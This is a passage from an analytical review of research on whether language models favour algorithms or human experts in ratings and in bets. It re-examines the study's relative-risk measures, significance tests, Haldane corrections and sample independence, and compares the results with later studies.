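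The eight models and six tasks make 48 pairs. RR<sub>ah</sub> was significantly above 1 in 35 of them, significantly below 1 in three, and not significantly different from 1 in the other ten. Five models (gpt-3.5-turbo, both Llama 3 models and both Claude 3 models) significantly favoured the algorithm on every task, which accounts for 30 of the 35 pairs. The other three, gpt-4-turbo and the two Llama 3.1 models, did so in only five of their 18 pairs. It is therefore more accurate to attribute a strong preference for the algorithm to five of the 2024 models than to language models in general.

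Some ratios were very large, such as claude-3-haiku's RR<sub>ah</sub> of 66.34 on recidivism. The numerator can't exceed 1, so the denominator can't exceed about 1.5%. This means claude-3-haiku almost never bet on the probation officer when the officer was designed to be right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%. On the same task, llama-3-8b bet on the algorithm every time. At the low end, claude-3-sonnet's ratio for romantic partners was 1.28. The median for the two Claude models was 1.74.

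### Betting on one of two algorithms

A preference for the algorithm could come from something else in the prompt, such as the layout of the records. To check this, Bo and colleagues repeated the test with two algorithms and no human, using the two tasks with the strongest preference for the algorithm. They called the agents "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" in the recidivism task, and used the random strings "g31XK" and "ELeyT" in the student task.

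The models chose Algorithm A 50% of the time. In the student task, they chose ELeyT 52% of the time, excluding gpt-3.5-turbo, which favoured ELeyT. Bo and colleagues left that model out and attribute its preference to chance. This is plausible because with eight models and two tasks, at least one false positive at the 5% level is more likely than not. But the meaningless string "ELeyT" may instead have influenced gpt-3.5-turbo.

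The control makes it unlikely that the prompt's layout or a general difficulty with reading track records produced the preference. Poor reading alone would make a model bet equally badly on both agents, whatever their names. The preference therefore probably depends on something about the contrast between a human and an algorithm.

The models' bets may depend on something other than whether the predictor is a human or a machine. In the heart disease prompt, "we" built the algorithm, while the cardiologist is an outsider whom "we" asked for predictions. A model that tends to please the person asking might bet on that person's own product. Replacing the human with a second algorithm removes this difference too, so the control can't separate the two explanations. A prompt in which the hospital employs the cardiologist and buys the algorithm from someone else would help separate them.

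### Could it be rational to bet on the worse algorithm?

Someone with good reason to think that algorithms are excellent at a task might attribute a score of five out of ten to bad luck. Bo and colleagues don't work out how strong that reason would have to be, but a standard calculation can show this. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for coin tosses, and it also works for right and wrong predictions.

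The idea is to express a belief about an agent's accuracy as if it came from earlier cases, *a* of them right and *b* of them wrong. (Formally, this is a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*.) After the agent gets *k* out of *n* new cases right, the probability that its next prediction will be right is

(*a* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

For the human, suppose we start with no opinion, so that every level of accuracy is equally likely. This "flat prior" corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. After nine correct predictions out of ten:

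(1 + 9) ÷ (2 + 10) = 10/12 = 83.3%

For the algorithm, suppose we start with a belief worth *N* earlier cases at 90% accuracy, so *a* = 0.9*N* and *b* = 0.1*N*. After five correct predictions out of ten, the probability is

(0.9*N* + 5) ÷ (*N* + 10)

The algorithm is the better bet only if this is more than 10/12:

0.9*N* + 5 > (10/12) × (*N* + 10)

0.0667*N* > 3.33

*N* > 50

An algorithm that was right in 45 of 50 cases and in 5 of the next 10 has been right in 50 of 60, or 83.3%.

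The answer depends heavily on how accurate we expected the algorithm to be:

| Expected accuracy of the algorithm | Earlier cases the belief must be worth |
|---|---|
| 83% or lower | No number is enough |
| 85% | More than 200 |
| 90% | More than 50 |
| 95% | More than 28 |
| 100% | More than 20 |

The 50 cases have to be about this particular algorithm. A belief worth 50 cases at 90% means being roughly 95% sure, before seeing any predictions, that the algorithm's accuracy is between 80% and 97%, but the only information the model has is that somebody has built an algorithm.

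Evidence from real predictions makes such confidence hard to justify for recidivism. In Dressel and Farid's study, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 people recruited online judged whether real defendants would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment tool. With an expected accuracy of 65%, no number of earlier cases would be enough to justify that confidence.

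The case for the algorithm is stronger in parts of cardiology. The review *Revolutionizing electrocardiography* cites a study in which a model classified heart rhythms with 90% accuracy, compared with 83% for cardiologists. But *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found no such general advantage. It compared formal diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment across 13 conditions, and in 36 of 46 comparisons the two missed a similar share of diagnoses.

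We could also object to the flat prior for the human. If cardiologists are usually right 83% of the time, nine out of ten may be partly good luck, just as five out of ten may be bad luck for the algorithm. Suppose we hold equally firm beliefs about both agents, each worth *N* cases, and expect the algorithm to be more accurate by *d*. The human's lead of four cases then cancels out when

*d* × *N* = 4

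The worse algorithm becomes the better bet at about 57 cases with the 7-point difference from the heart rhythm study, and at about 133 cases with the 3-point difference for recidivism. So a well-informed person could defend the bet in principle, but only by assuming that an unknown expert and algorithm closely resemble the ones in published studies.

The 2024 models don't seem to have based their bets on real accuracy rates. The known advantage of algorithms is larger for heart rhythms than for recidivism, yet the models favoured the algorithm much more on recidivism than on heart disease. The accuracy figures are only a rough guide, because the people in the recidivism study weren't probation officers and classifying heart rhythms is only one part of diagnosing heart disease.

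The coin experiments also make a stubborn prior a less likely explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that several small open models started out expecting too many heads, then adjusted to the tosses they were shown roughly as the formula requires. Three examples were enough to improve their predictions noticeably. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, chose almost at random in the betting test. Apparently a model can adjust to one sequence of heads and tails but still fail to compare two columns of predictions with a third column of outcomes.

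### Larger models and newer models

Bo and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how a model's size and the identity of the stronger predictor affect the chance of a correct bet. With *A* = 1 when the algorithm is stronger, *L* = 1 for the larger model in each family, and 0 otherwise, the 2024 result is

*x* = −0.78 + 2.04*A* + 1.52*L* + 0.58*AL*

The number *x* is the logarithm of the odds of a correct bet, and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). For a smaller model facing a stronger human, *A* and *L* are both 0, so *x* = −0.78 and the probability is 31%. Doing the same for the other combinations, and for the regression from January 2026, gives these chances of a correct bet on a typical task:

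| Models | Human is stronger | Algorithm is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 bet on the algorithm 78% of the time when it was stronger than the human and 69% of the time when it was weaker, so the records hardly affected their bets. When the human was stronger, they did worse than if they had chosen at random. The records affected the larger models' bets much more, but these models still bet on the weaker algorithm about a third of the time. A separate regression on only the prompts with a stronger human estimates this rate at 26% for the larger models and 68% for the smaller ones.

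Bo and colleagues conclude that larger models are less appreciative of algorithms. They certainly make fewer mistakes in the algorithm's favour. But the same regression suggests that the larger models' underlying preference was no weaker. Consider the odds of betting on the algorithm:

| Models, 2024 | Algorithm is stronger | Algorithm is weaker | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
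| Larger | 29 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

If a model had no preference, its odds in the first two columns would be reciprocals. For example, odds of 29 to 1 in favour of a stronger algorithm would be paired with 29 to 1 against a weaker one, and the midpoint of the two (their geometric mean) would be 1 to 1. The midpoint roughly estimates how a model would bet if the two records were equally good. By this measure, the larger models favoured the algorithm at least as much as the smaller ones did. They lost fewer bets because the records influenced them more.

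*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between small and large models in predicting coin tosses. Among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the smaller ones tended to react too little to a run of tosses, while the larger ones often reacted too much and became overconfident. However, Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in another family of models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

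As with the ratings, the evidence for an effect of size comes from only four pairs of models, however small the *p*-values are. One of the smaller models bet at random, and about three quarters of the replies from one of the larger models are missing because they were neutral.

By January 2026 the mistakes had almost disappeared. The new regression still shows an advantage for a stronger algorithm over a stronger human, but it is not quite statistically significant (coefficient 1.46, *p* = 0.06). The advantage is only about 5 percentage points for the smaller models and 3 for the larger ones. Bo and colleagues attribute most of the change to better mathematical reasoning, which makes the newer models much better at working out which agent has been more accurate.

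That improvement makes it harder to tell whether the preference for algorithms has weakened. The midpoint odds in 2026 are about 2.1 to 1 for the smaller models and 2.9 to 1 for the larger ones, not far below the 2024 values, although the estimates are very uncertain. When one agent gets nine out of ten right and the other five, a model that reads the records well will bet correctly even if it moderately prefers algorithms. Closer records, such as seven out of ten against six, would make such a preference much easier to detect.

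## How relative risk compares the ratings with the bets

Ratings are numbers and bets are choices, so the results of the two tests are on different scales. Bo and colleagues reduced both to the share of responses that favour the human, then divided one share by the other. This gives the stated-revealed ratio:

RR<sub>sr</sub> = P(favours the human in ratings) ÷ P(chooses the human in bets)

Medical researchers use relative risk to compare, for example, the rate of a disease in smokers and non-smokers. Here, it is the share of a model's ratings that favour the human divided by the share of its bets that do. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal. If a model favours the human in 80% of its ratings and 40% of its bets, the relative risk is 2.

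In mid-2024 the ratio was above 1 for all eight models, and in January 2026 it was below 1 for all six. But a model without bias in its bets can have any ratio from 0 to 2, depending on its ratings, so 1 is not the value to expect from it.

### Turning a rating into a choice

A positive trust gap counts as choosing the human, whatever its size. A model that rates the cardiologist 81 and the algorithm 80 counts the same as one that rates them 90 and 30. Some rule like this is necessary because a bet records only which of the two the model chose. This rule matches how someone would bet if they always followed the higher rating.

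Under this rule, the stated share depends partly on how much a model's replies vary. Suppose the gap averages 2 points in the human's favour, with a standard deviation of 2 points from reply to reply. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the human is rated higher in about 84% of replies. With the same average and a standard deviation of 1 point, the figure is 98%. Lowering the temperature makes replies more alike, so it can make a slight average preference show up in nearly every reply.

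The comparison covers only the six tasks that appear in both tests, so each model's ratio is based on up to 600 ratings and up to 1,200 bets.

Neutral responses complicate both shares. Bo and colleagues excluded neutral bets from their analyses, presumably including this one. The decision matters most for gpt-4-turbo, which bet in only about 307 of its 1,200 replies. Suppose that half of those bets were on the human and that the model favoured the human in 90% of its ratings:

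| Treatment of neutral bets | Bets on the human | Replies counted | Revealed share | RR<sub>sr</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 154 | 307 | 50% | 1.8 |
| Counted as not choosing the human | 154 | 1,200 | 13% | 7.0 |

The paper doesn't specify how the ratio treats neutral ratings (ties). Leaving them out could raise a share from below 50% to above it, as with the newer models' win rates.

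### What the 2024 ratios imply

The ratios in 2024 ranged from 1.29 for claude-3-sonnet to 8.52 for claude-3-haiku, with a median of 2.62. All eight were significantly above 1 (*p* < 0.001). Bo and colleagues plot the underlying shares without printing their values, but the ratios and a few remarks in the text limit what the values could be.

Claude-3-haiku's relative risk was 8.52. Since a model can favour the human in at most 100% of its ratings, claude-3-haiku bet on the human at most 1 ÷ 8.52 = 11.7% of the time, or about 140 times in 1,200 prompts. Bo and colleagues also report that it favoured the human in more than half of its ratings, so it bet on the human more than 0.5 ÷ 8.52 = 5.9% of the time. The human was the stronger predictor in 600 of the prompts, and the model bet correctly in at most 140 ÷ 600 = 23% of those.

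The same reasoning applies to the median. Four of the eight models had ratios of at least 2.62, so each of them bet on the human at most 38% of the time.

A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that a model's ratings and bets favour different agents. They did for six of the models, which favoured the human in more than half of their ratings and the algorithm in more than half of their bets. The other two were consistent in direction:

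| Model | Favours the human in ratings | Chooses the human in bets | RR<sub>sr</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3-sonnet | Below 50% | Below 39% | 1.29 |
| llama-3.1-8b | Above 50% | Above 50% | Between 1 and 2 |

Claude-3-sonnet favoured the algorithm in both tests, but more strongly when betting. Llama-3.1-8b favoured the human in both, more strongly when rating.

These labels depend only on which side of 50% a share falls. Bo and colleagues describe llama-3.1-8b as averse to algorithms in its bets but also say it bet at random, so its share was probably only a little above half. They count gpt-4-turbo among the six models with opposing biases, although it usually backed the stronger predictor when it bet at all. A revealed share of 49% would be enough to put it in that group.

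The result for claude-3-sonnet can be consistent with its ratings, because the ratio covers only six tasks, while the mean trust gap of 5.14 points in the human's favour covers all 27. If the gap averaged −2 on those six tasks and 7.2 on the other 21, the overall mean would still be about 5.14.

A few large gaps in the human's favour could also outweigh more frequent small leads for the algorithm, as probably happened with the newer models. Or ties could have lowered the stated share. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

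### The ratio for a model with unbiased bets

Because the betting test is balanced, a model that always bets on the better record chooses the human about 50% of the time, and

RR<sub>sr</sub> = stated share ÷ 0.5 = 2 × stated share

If this model favours the human in 90% of its ratings, its ratio is 1.8. That ratio would be highly significant by the test Bo and colleagues used, even though the model's bets are correct and its ratings, which it gave without seeing track records, may be sensible too.

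But its ratio can't exceed 2. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, show that a relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline rate. If half of all non-smokers had a disease, it could be at most twice as common among smokers. The baseline here is the share of bets on the human, and a baseline of 50% gives a maximum of 2.

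This makes 2 a more informative threshold than 1. At least four of the 2024 models exceeded it, so their bets must have favoured the algorithm, whatever their ratings were. A ratio between 1 and 2 is ambiguous without the two shares, and so is a ratio of exactly 2, as these invented models show:

| Pattern | Favours the human in ratings | Chooses the human in bets | RR<sub>sr</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
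| Always rates the human higher, bets on the better record | 100% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Usually rates the human higher, bets slightly favour the algorithm | 90% | 45% | 2.0 |
| No preference in ratings, bets favour the algorithm | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Favours the algorithm in both | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |

Splitting the ratio into two factors separates these cases:

RR<sub>sr</sub> = (stated share ÷ 0.5) × (0.5 ÷ revealed share)

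The first factor measures how far the ratings favour the human, and the second measures how far the bets favour the algorithm. In the first row of the table, the factors are 2 and 1, so the whole difference comes from the ratings. In the third row, they are 1 and 2, so it all comes from the bets. For claude-3-haiku, the second factor was at least 4.3. For claude-3-sonnet, the first factor was below 1 and the second was above 1.29, so its bets account for the entire discrepancy.

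The second factor has the same weakness as the algorithm-human ratio, because random betting and perfect betting both give a value of 1. The revealed share has to be read alongside the accuracy of the bets.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests are hard to compare directly. They chose to stay close to the experiments on people instead of writing matching prompts for the two tests, and they point out that studies of people also tend to measure stated and revealed preferences with different methods. These are fair reasons for the design, but they don't make 1 the right benchmark for the ratio.

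### Which side moved by January 2026

Bo and colleagues found a ratio below 1 for all six newer models, with *p* < 0.01 for all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. They describe the newer models' stated preference for algorithms as much stronger than that of the older models, and their revealed preference as slightly weaker.

Their regressions give a rough idea of how the bets changed. In 2024, the estimated chance that a smaller model would bet on the human was 31% when the human was stronger and 22% when the algorithm was. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the average is 27%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

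| Models | Estimated share of bets on the human |
|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 27% |
| Larger, 2024 | 36% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 48% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 48% |

The newer models' bets were therefore close to the 50% that correct betting produces. To have a ratio below 1, they must have favoured the human in fewer than about 48% of their ratings. In 2024, seven of the eight models favoured the human in more than half of their ratings.

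Changes in both the ratings and the bets lowered the ratio. The 2024 median of 2.62 and an average revealed share of 31% imply a typical stated share of about 82%. If only the bets had changed, the ratio would have fallen to about 82 ÷ 48 = 1.7, so the rest of the fall, to below 1, must come from the ratings. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but correct betting alone clearly couldn't have pushed the ratio below 1.

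When the revealed share is close to half, the ratio is roughly twice the stated share, so it adds very little information. The "reversed" gap of January 2026 mostly restates that the newer models rated the algorithm higher more often than not. It isn't the opposite of the 2024 result, in which several models bet on an algorithm with a much worse record than the human's.

Ties could create a reversal where there is no preference. Suppose a newer model rates the human higher in 40% of replies, the algorithm higher in 40% and both equal in 20%, and its revealed share is 48%. If ties stay in the total, the stated share is 40% and the ratio is 0.83. Without ties, the stated share is 50% and the ratio is 1.04. The newer models' average trust gaps were near zero, so they may well have tied more often than the older ones.

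The smaller model in each family had the higher ratio in both years, which Bo and colleagues read as a continuing pattern. But ratings and bets agree when the ratio is 1, and the values had fallen below 1 by 2026. The higher ratio therefore put the smaller models further from agreement in 2024 but closer to it in 2026. By this measure, the larger models were the less consistent ones in 2026, and they also bet more accurately.

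### Other ways to compare the two shares

The same responses can give different relative risks, depending on which outcome we count. If a model favours the human in 90% of its ratings and 45% of its bets, it is 90 ÷ 45 = 2 times as likely to favour the human when rating. Assuming no ties, it favours the algorithm in the other 10% of its ratings and 55% of its bets, so it is 55 ÷ 10 = 5.5 times as likely to favour the algorithm when betting.

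*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. If a program detects a disease in 75% of patients in one group and 90% in another, the relative risk of detection is 0.83. The program misses the disease in 25% and 10% of patients, so the relative risk of a miss is 2.5. The paper's example of an acceptable range is 0.80 to 1.25, so the program would look fair by the first measure and very unfair by the second.

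Two common alternatives don't have this problem. The risk difference subtracts one share from the other, which gives 90 − 45 = 45 percentage points. Counting choices of the algorithm changes only the sign. The odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. A share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 45% means odds of 0.82 to 1, so

odds ratio = (0.90 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.45 ÷ 0.55) = 11

Counting choices of the algorithm gives 1/11, an effect of the same strength in the opposite direction. The odds ratio is also the product of the two relative risks, since 2 × 5.5 = 11. Applied to three of the invented models above, the measures give very different impressions:

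| Stated share | Revealed share | Relative risk, human | Relative risk, algorithm | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 45 points | 11.0 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 25 points | 3.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 10 points | 2.3 |

Only the relative risk for choosing the human treats all three models alike. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Risks of 90% and 45% give a relative risk of 2, but so do risks of 0.2% and 0.1%, which differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

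Readers often mistake odds ratios for relative risks, but an odds ratio of 11 doesn't mean that a choice is 11 times as likely. George and colleagues cite a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which contained this mistake.

Bo and colleagues also confuse the two in the early version of the experiment on language models. In one betting task, GPT-3.5 bet on a statistical model 39% of the time in prompts that showed the statistical model's forecasts, and 82% of the time in prompts that showed its competitor's. They report a "log odds ratio" of −1.07. But their formula divides the probabilities, not the odds, so −1.07 is the base-2 logarithm of a relative risk of about 0.48. The actual odds ratio is 0.14, whose base-2 logarithm is −2.83. They interpret their result as meaning that GPT-3.5 was half as likely to choose the statistical model, which is correct for a relative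 risk.

The difference in percentage points is probably the easiest measure to interpret for the stated-revealed comparison, especially alongside the two shares, but it doesn't remove the problem with the benchmark. A model that favours the human in 90% of its ratings and bets perfectly still has a difference of 40 points.

### Fisher's exact test and the Haldane correction

Bo and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether each ratio differed from 1. Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, recounts that the test began with an experiment on tea. A woman said she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, so the statistician Ronald Fisher gave her eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone guessing which four had the milk first would be right 1 time in 70, or 1.4% of the time.

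The test works the same way for ratings and bets. A model with shares of 90% and 45%, and no neutral responses, would produce this table:

| | Human | Algorithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Bets | 540 | 660 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,080 | 720 | 1,800 |

The test keeps the totals fixed and assumes that the 1,080 human choices are distributed at random among the 1,800 responses. On average, 360 would fall among the ratings. The *p*-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a result at least as uneven as the one observed. The ratings contain 540 human choices, about 18 standard deviations above the average, so the *p*-value is practically zero.

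With samples this large, a much smaller difference of about 8 percentage points is enough to give *p* < 0.001 when the shares are near 50%. We can therefore learn little about the size of the 2024 ratios from the *p*-values that Bo and colleagues report.

The Haldane correction deals with a different problem. In the betting test, llama-3-8b never bet on the probation officer, so its algorithm-human ratio has a zero in the denominator and no defined value. The correction adds half a response to each count. For *X*<sub>1</sub> choices out of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> out of *n*<sub>2</sub>, *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* gives the corrected relative risk as

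(*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5) ÷ (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1) × (*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1) ÷ (*X*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5)

The model llama-3-8b made 100 correct bets out of 100 when the algorithm was stronger and none out of 100 when the officer was. Adding 0.5 to both counts gives a relative risk of 100.5 ÷ 0.5 = 201. This number is finite, but it depends heavily on the choice of 0.5. Adding 0.1 instead would give 1,001.

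In that paper, the correction applies only when a model makes the same choice every time in at least one of the two groups, but Bo and colleagues seem to have applied it more widely. They report an algorithm-human ratio of 18.09 for llama-3-8b on the student task. Dividing one whole number of bets out of 100 by another can't give 18.09, but 99 and 5 correct bets give 99.5 ÷ 5.5 = 18.09 with the correction, and 19.8 without it. Similarly, claude-3-haiku's ratio of 66.34 on recidivism is almost exactly what 99 and 1 correct bets would give with the correction. Without it, that ratio would be 99.

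Bo and colleagues describe their tests of the bets as "Haldane-corrected Fisher's exact tests", which can't be literally right. Liu points out that Fisher's test needs whole numbers, so it can't use counts with 0.5 added. Presumably the *p*-values come from the original counts and the ratios from the corrected ones.

The correction barely changes the stated-revealed ratio, which pools six tasks. Even claude-3-haiku bet on the human at least 70 times across them, so adding half a bet changes its ratio by less than 1%.

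### How many independent answers there are

Fisher's test assumes the responses are independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, illustrates what can go wrong with a million data packets sent through one simulated network. The guide calls treating these as a million experiments pseudoreplication, because all the packets share the same network and the same random starting conditions. It usually recommends summarising each independent run as a single number and comparing those numbers.

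Whether a language model's replies to repeated prompts count as independent depends on the conclusion being drawn. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, accepts that fresh replies to the same prompt may be independent draws from that model's output. They still differ from answers given by different people, because one set of parameters produced them all. A tiny *p*-value can therefore show that claude-3-haiku responds differently to these two sets of prompts, but not that the difference would appear with other tasks, wording or models.

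The ratings lack even this limited independence. Each reply contains ratings for the whole list of tasks, so the 600 ratings in the comparison come from only 100 replies, and a reply that has a high rating for algorithms on one task may also have a high rating on the next. The temperature of 0.3 also keeps replies to the same question similar. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that such low variation makes a study's statistical power look much higher than it is, and recommends basing sample sizes on independent units such as distinct prompt conditions.

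A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* responses come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how similar the responses within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent responses. With 600 ratings in six groups of 100 and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.5, the result is 600 ÷ 50.5, or about 12. If a model always gave the same answer to the same task, it would be 6.

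Counting each task once makes very small *p*-values impossible. Even if a model favoured the human more in its ratings than in its bets on all six tasks, the probability of all six agreeing by chance, in either direction, would be 2 ÷ 2<sup>6</sup>, or 3.1%. This is significant at the usual 5% level but far above the reported *p* < 0.001.

The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models in the same family probably share much of their training. If the eight models in 2024 were independent and each equally likely to have a relative risk above or below 1, all eight would land on the same side 0.8% of the time. But they come from four families, and four independent families would land on the same side 12.5% of the time. For the three companies behind the January 2026 models, the figure is 25%.

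The largest 2024 effects are still convincing for the models and prompts that produced them. Claude-3-haiku bet on the human less than 12% of the time, although the human had the better record in about half of the prompts, and that gap is large enough to be clear without a *p*-value. The ratios close to 1, including most of those from January 2026, are less certain.

### Measurements on later models

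No published study appears to have repeated both tests on models released after January 2026. The closest later work measures something else or uses older models.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models judge comments containing logical fallacies. The comments were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both together, or had no label. The 505 human participants were more easily fooled by fallacies labelled as human-written, and trusted those comments more. The judgments of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed comparatively little with the label. The models' result fits the small average trust gaps of January 2026, but the study had no bets or track records, so it can't provide a stated-revealed ratio.

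*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers twenty leading models from ten providers. It tests choice more strictly than a bet with imaginary money does, because the models have to perform the tasks they choose. However, they choose between kinds of work, such as a shorter and a longer version of the same task, rather than between a human and an algorithm.

Results for other biases suggest that the January 2026 findings may not carry over to later models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, as differences in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

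| Model | Confirmation effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.2 points | 9.9 to 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 points | −5.7 to 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 points | −4.8 to 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +42.0 points | 34.6 to 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +43.5 points | 34.8 to 51.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in this table that was also in the January rerun. The newer Claude models showed no clear effect, while both GPT-5.6 models showed a very large one. If preferences between humans and algorithms vary as much from model to model, one new model's stated-revealed ratio would be a poor guide to another's.

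## Other tests of whether models follow humans or machines

At a workshop in May 2024, Bo and colleagues reported an earlier, different betting test in which GPT-3.5 seemed averse to algorithms in both its choices and its ratings. In the later bets described above, the same model favoured the algorithm on every task.

Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of "aversion". In the workshop study, it meant that GPT-3.5 chose the algorithm less often after seeing the algorithm's forecasts. The later study measured how often models chose the algorithm at all. Other researchers have since given models advice from experts, friends, AI assistants and unnamed people, and their results depend heavily on how the prompt describes the human.

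### The 2024 workshop study

The workshop study copied the 2015 experiment on people, replacing the human participants with 50 conversations in each of its four conditions. In the condition that showed both sets of forecasts, GPT-3.5 read a few facts about a student, such as the number of failed courses and weekly study hours. It guessed the student's percentile rank, with 1 as the best, and then saw a statistical model's prediction and the true rank. In the printed example, GPT-3.5 guessed 70 and the statistical model predicted 36 for a student whose true rank was 20.

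After a prompt covering up to 15 students, GPT-3.5 was told it would earn a dollar if the forecast it used for one last student was within five percentiles of that student's rank. It had to choose between its own forecast and the statistical model's.

| Condition | What GPT-3.5 had seen | Chose the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Human | Its own forecasts and the true ranks | 49 of 50 (98%) |
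| Statistical model | The statistical model's forecasts and the true ranks | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Both | Both sets of forecasts and the true ranks | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Bo and colleagues give the last figure as 34% in their text. But they also report that GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model in 39% of the conversations that showed its forecasts. That figure averages the last two rows, which are of equal size, so

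(12 + *x*) ÷ 2 = 39

*x* = 66

The counts in the table also exactly reproduce both of the paper's chi-square statistics for this experiment (81.37 and 14.61), so the 34% is almost certainly the share of conversations in which GPT-3.5 chose its own forecast. The text describes the first two rows only as "almost always", but their exact counts follow from the same statistics.

The mistake matters because the "both" condition is the closest to the later bets, in which models always saw two track records. After seeing both records, GPT-3.5 chose the algorithm about twice as often as it chose itself. The mistaken figure of 34% would mean that it usually rejected the algorithm.

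### A drop in choices and a level of choice

GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model 99% of the time when it had not seen that model's forecasts and 39% of the time when it had. Bo and colleagues called this 60-point drop "aversion", following the 2015 experiment. The later bets measured only a level, meaning the share of choices that went to the algorithm, and not how that share changed after seeing its forecasts.

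GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model every time before it had any evidence about either forecaster. It then saw forecasts that missed by 15 or 20 percentiles, so some loss of confidence would be reasonable. The drop to 12% is harder to defend, because in that condition GPT-3.5 had seen only the statistical model's errors and had no reason to think its own forecasts were better. When it also saw its own errors, it chose the statistical model most of the time. People who saw both sets of errors did not recover in this way.

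This version of the test also had no human in it, because GPT-3.5 was choosing between a statistical model and itself. Bo and colleagues repeated the test with three other alternatives to the statistical model: another participant, a college student and an expert in the task. The "other participant" was the median of GPT-3.5's own earlier forecasts, and the paper mentions no forecasts from real people.

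With five tasks, this made 20 set-ups of 200 conversations each. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model after seeing that model's forecasts. In half of these conversations, GPT-3.5 had also seen the alternative's forecasts.

| Task | Against itself | Against another participant | Against a college student | Against an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 39% | 87% | 44% | 60% |
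| Airport rank | 28% | 94% | 87% | 68% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 98% | 81% | 24% |
| Recidivism | 93% | 94% | 85% | 11% |
| Film ratings | 67% | 93% | 92% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model more than half the time in 15 of the 20 set-ups, and 71% of the time on average. Bo and colleagues classify 12 of the set-ups as averse, largely because GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model significantly less often after seeing its forecasts. In seven of those 12, it still chose the statistical model most of the time. On recidivism, it chose the statistical model over itself in 93% of conversations, so the drop was at most seven percentage points. The later study would have counted the 93% result as a strong preference for the algorithm.

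GPT-3.5 chose the statistical model over another participant in 94% of conversations about recidivism, but over an expert probation officer in only 11%. The figure was almost the same, 12%, in the conversations that showed the officer's forecasts. When GPT-3.5 saw both the officer's and the model's forecasts, it can have chosen the model at most 22% of the time, because the 11% averages that condition with another of equal size. The same reasoning gives at most 48% for heart disease, where the expert was a cardiologist.

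In the later bets, GPT-3.5 favoured the algorithm over the same two kinds of expert. The difference between a drop and a level therefore explains most of the conflict between the two studies, but not the part about these experts.

Bo and colleagues also ran a regression on the conversations with a college student or an expert. Calling the human an expert had the largest effect, cutting the odds of choosing the statistical model to about an eighth. But when forecasting student performance, GPT-3.5 chose the college student over the statistical model more often than it chose the expert.

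### Experts, friends and other language models

Newer models also respond strongly to the word "expert". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 900 yes-or-no questions. A third of the questions were about a short text, a third needed several steps of reasoning, and a third required a moral judgment. Each model first answered every question without advice.

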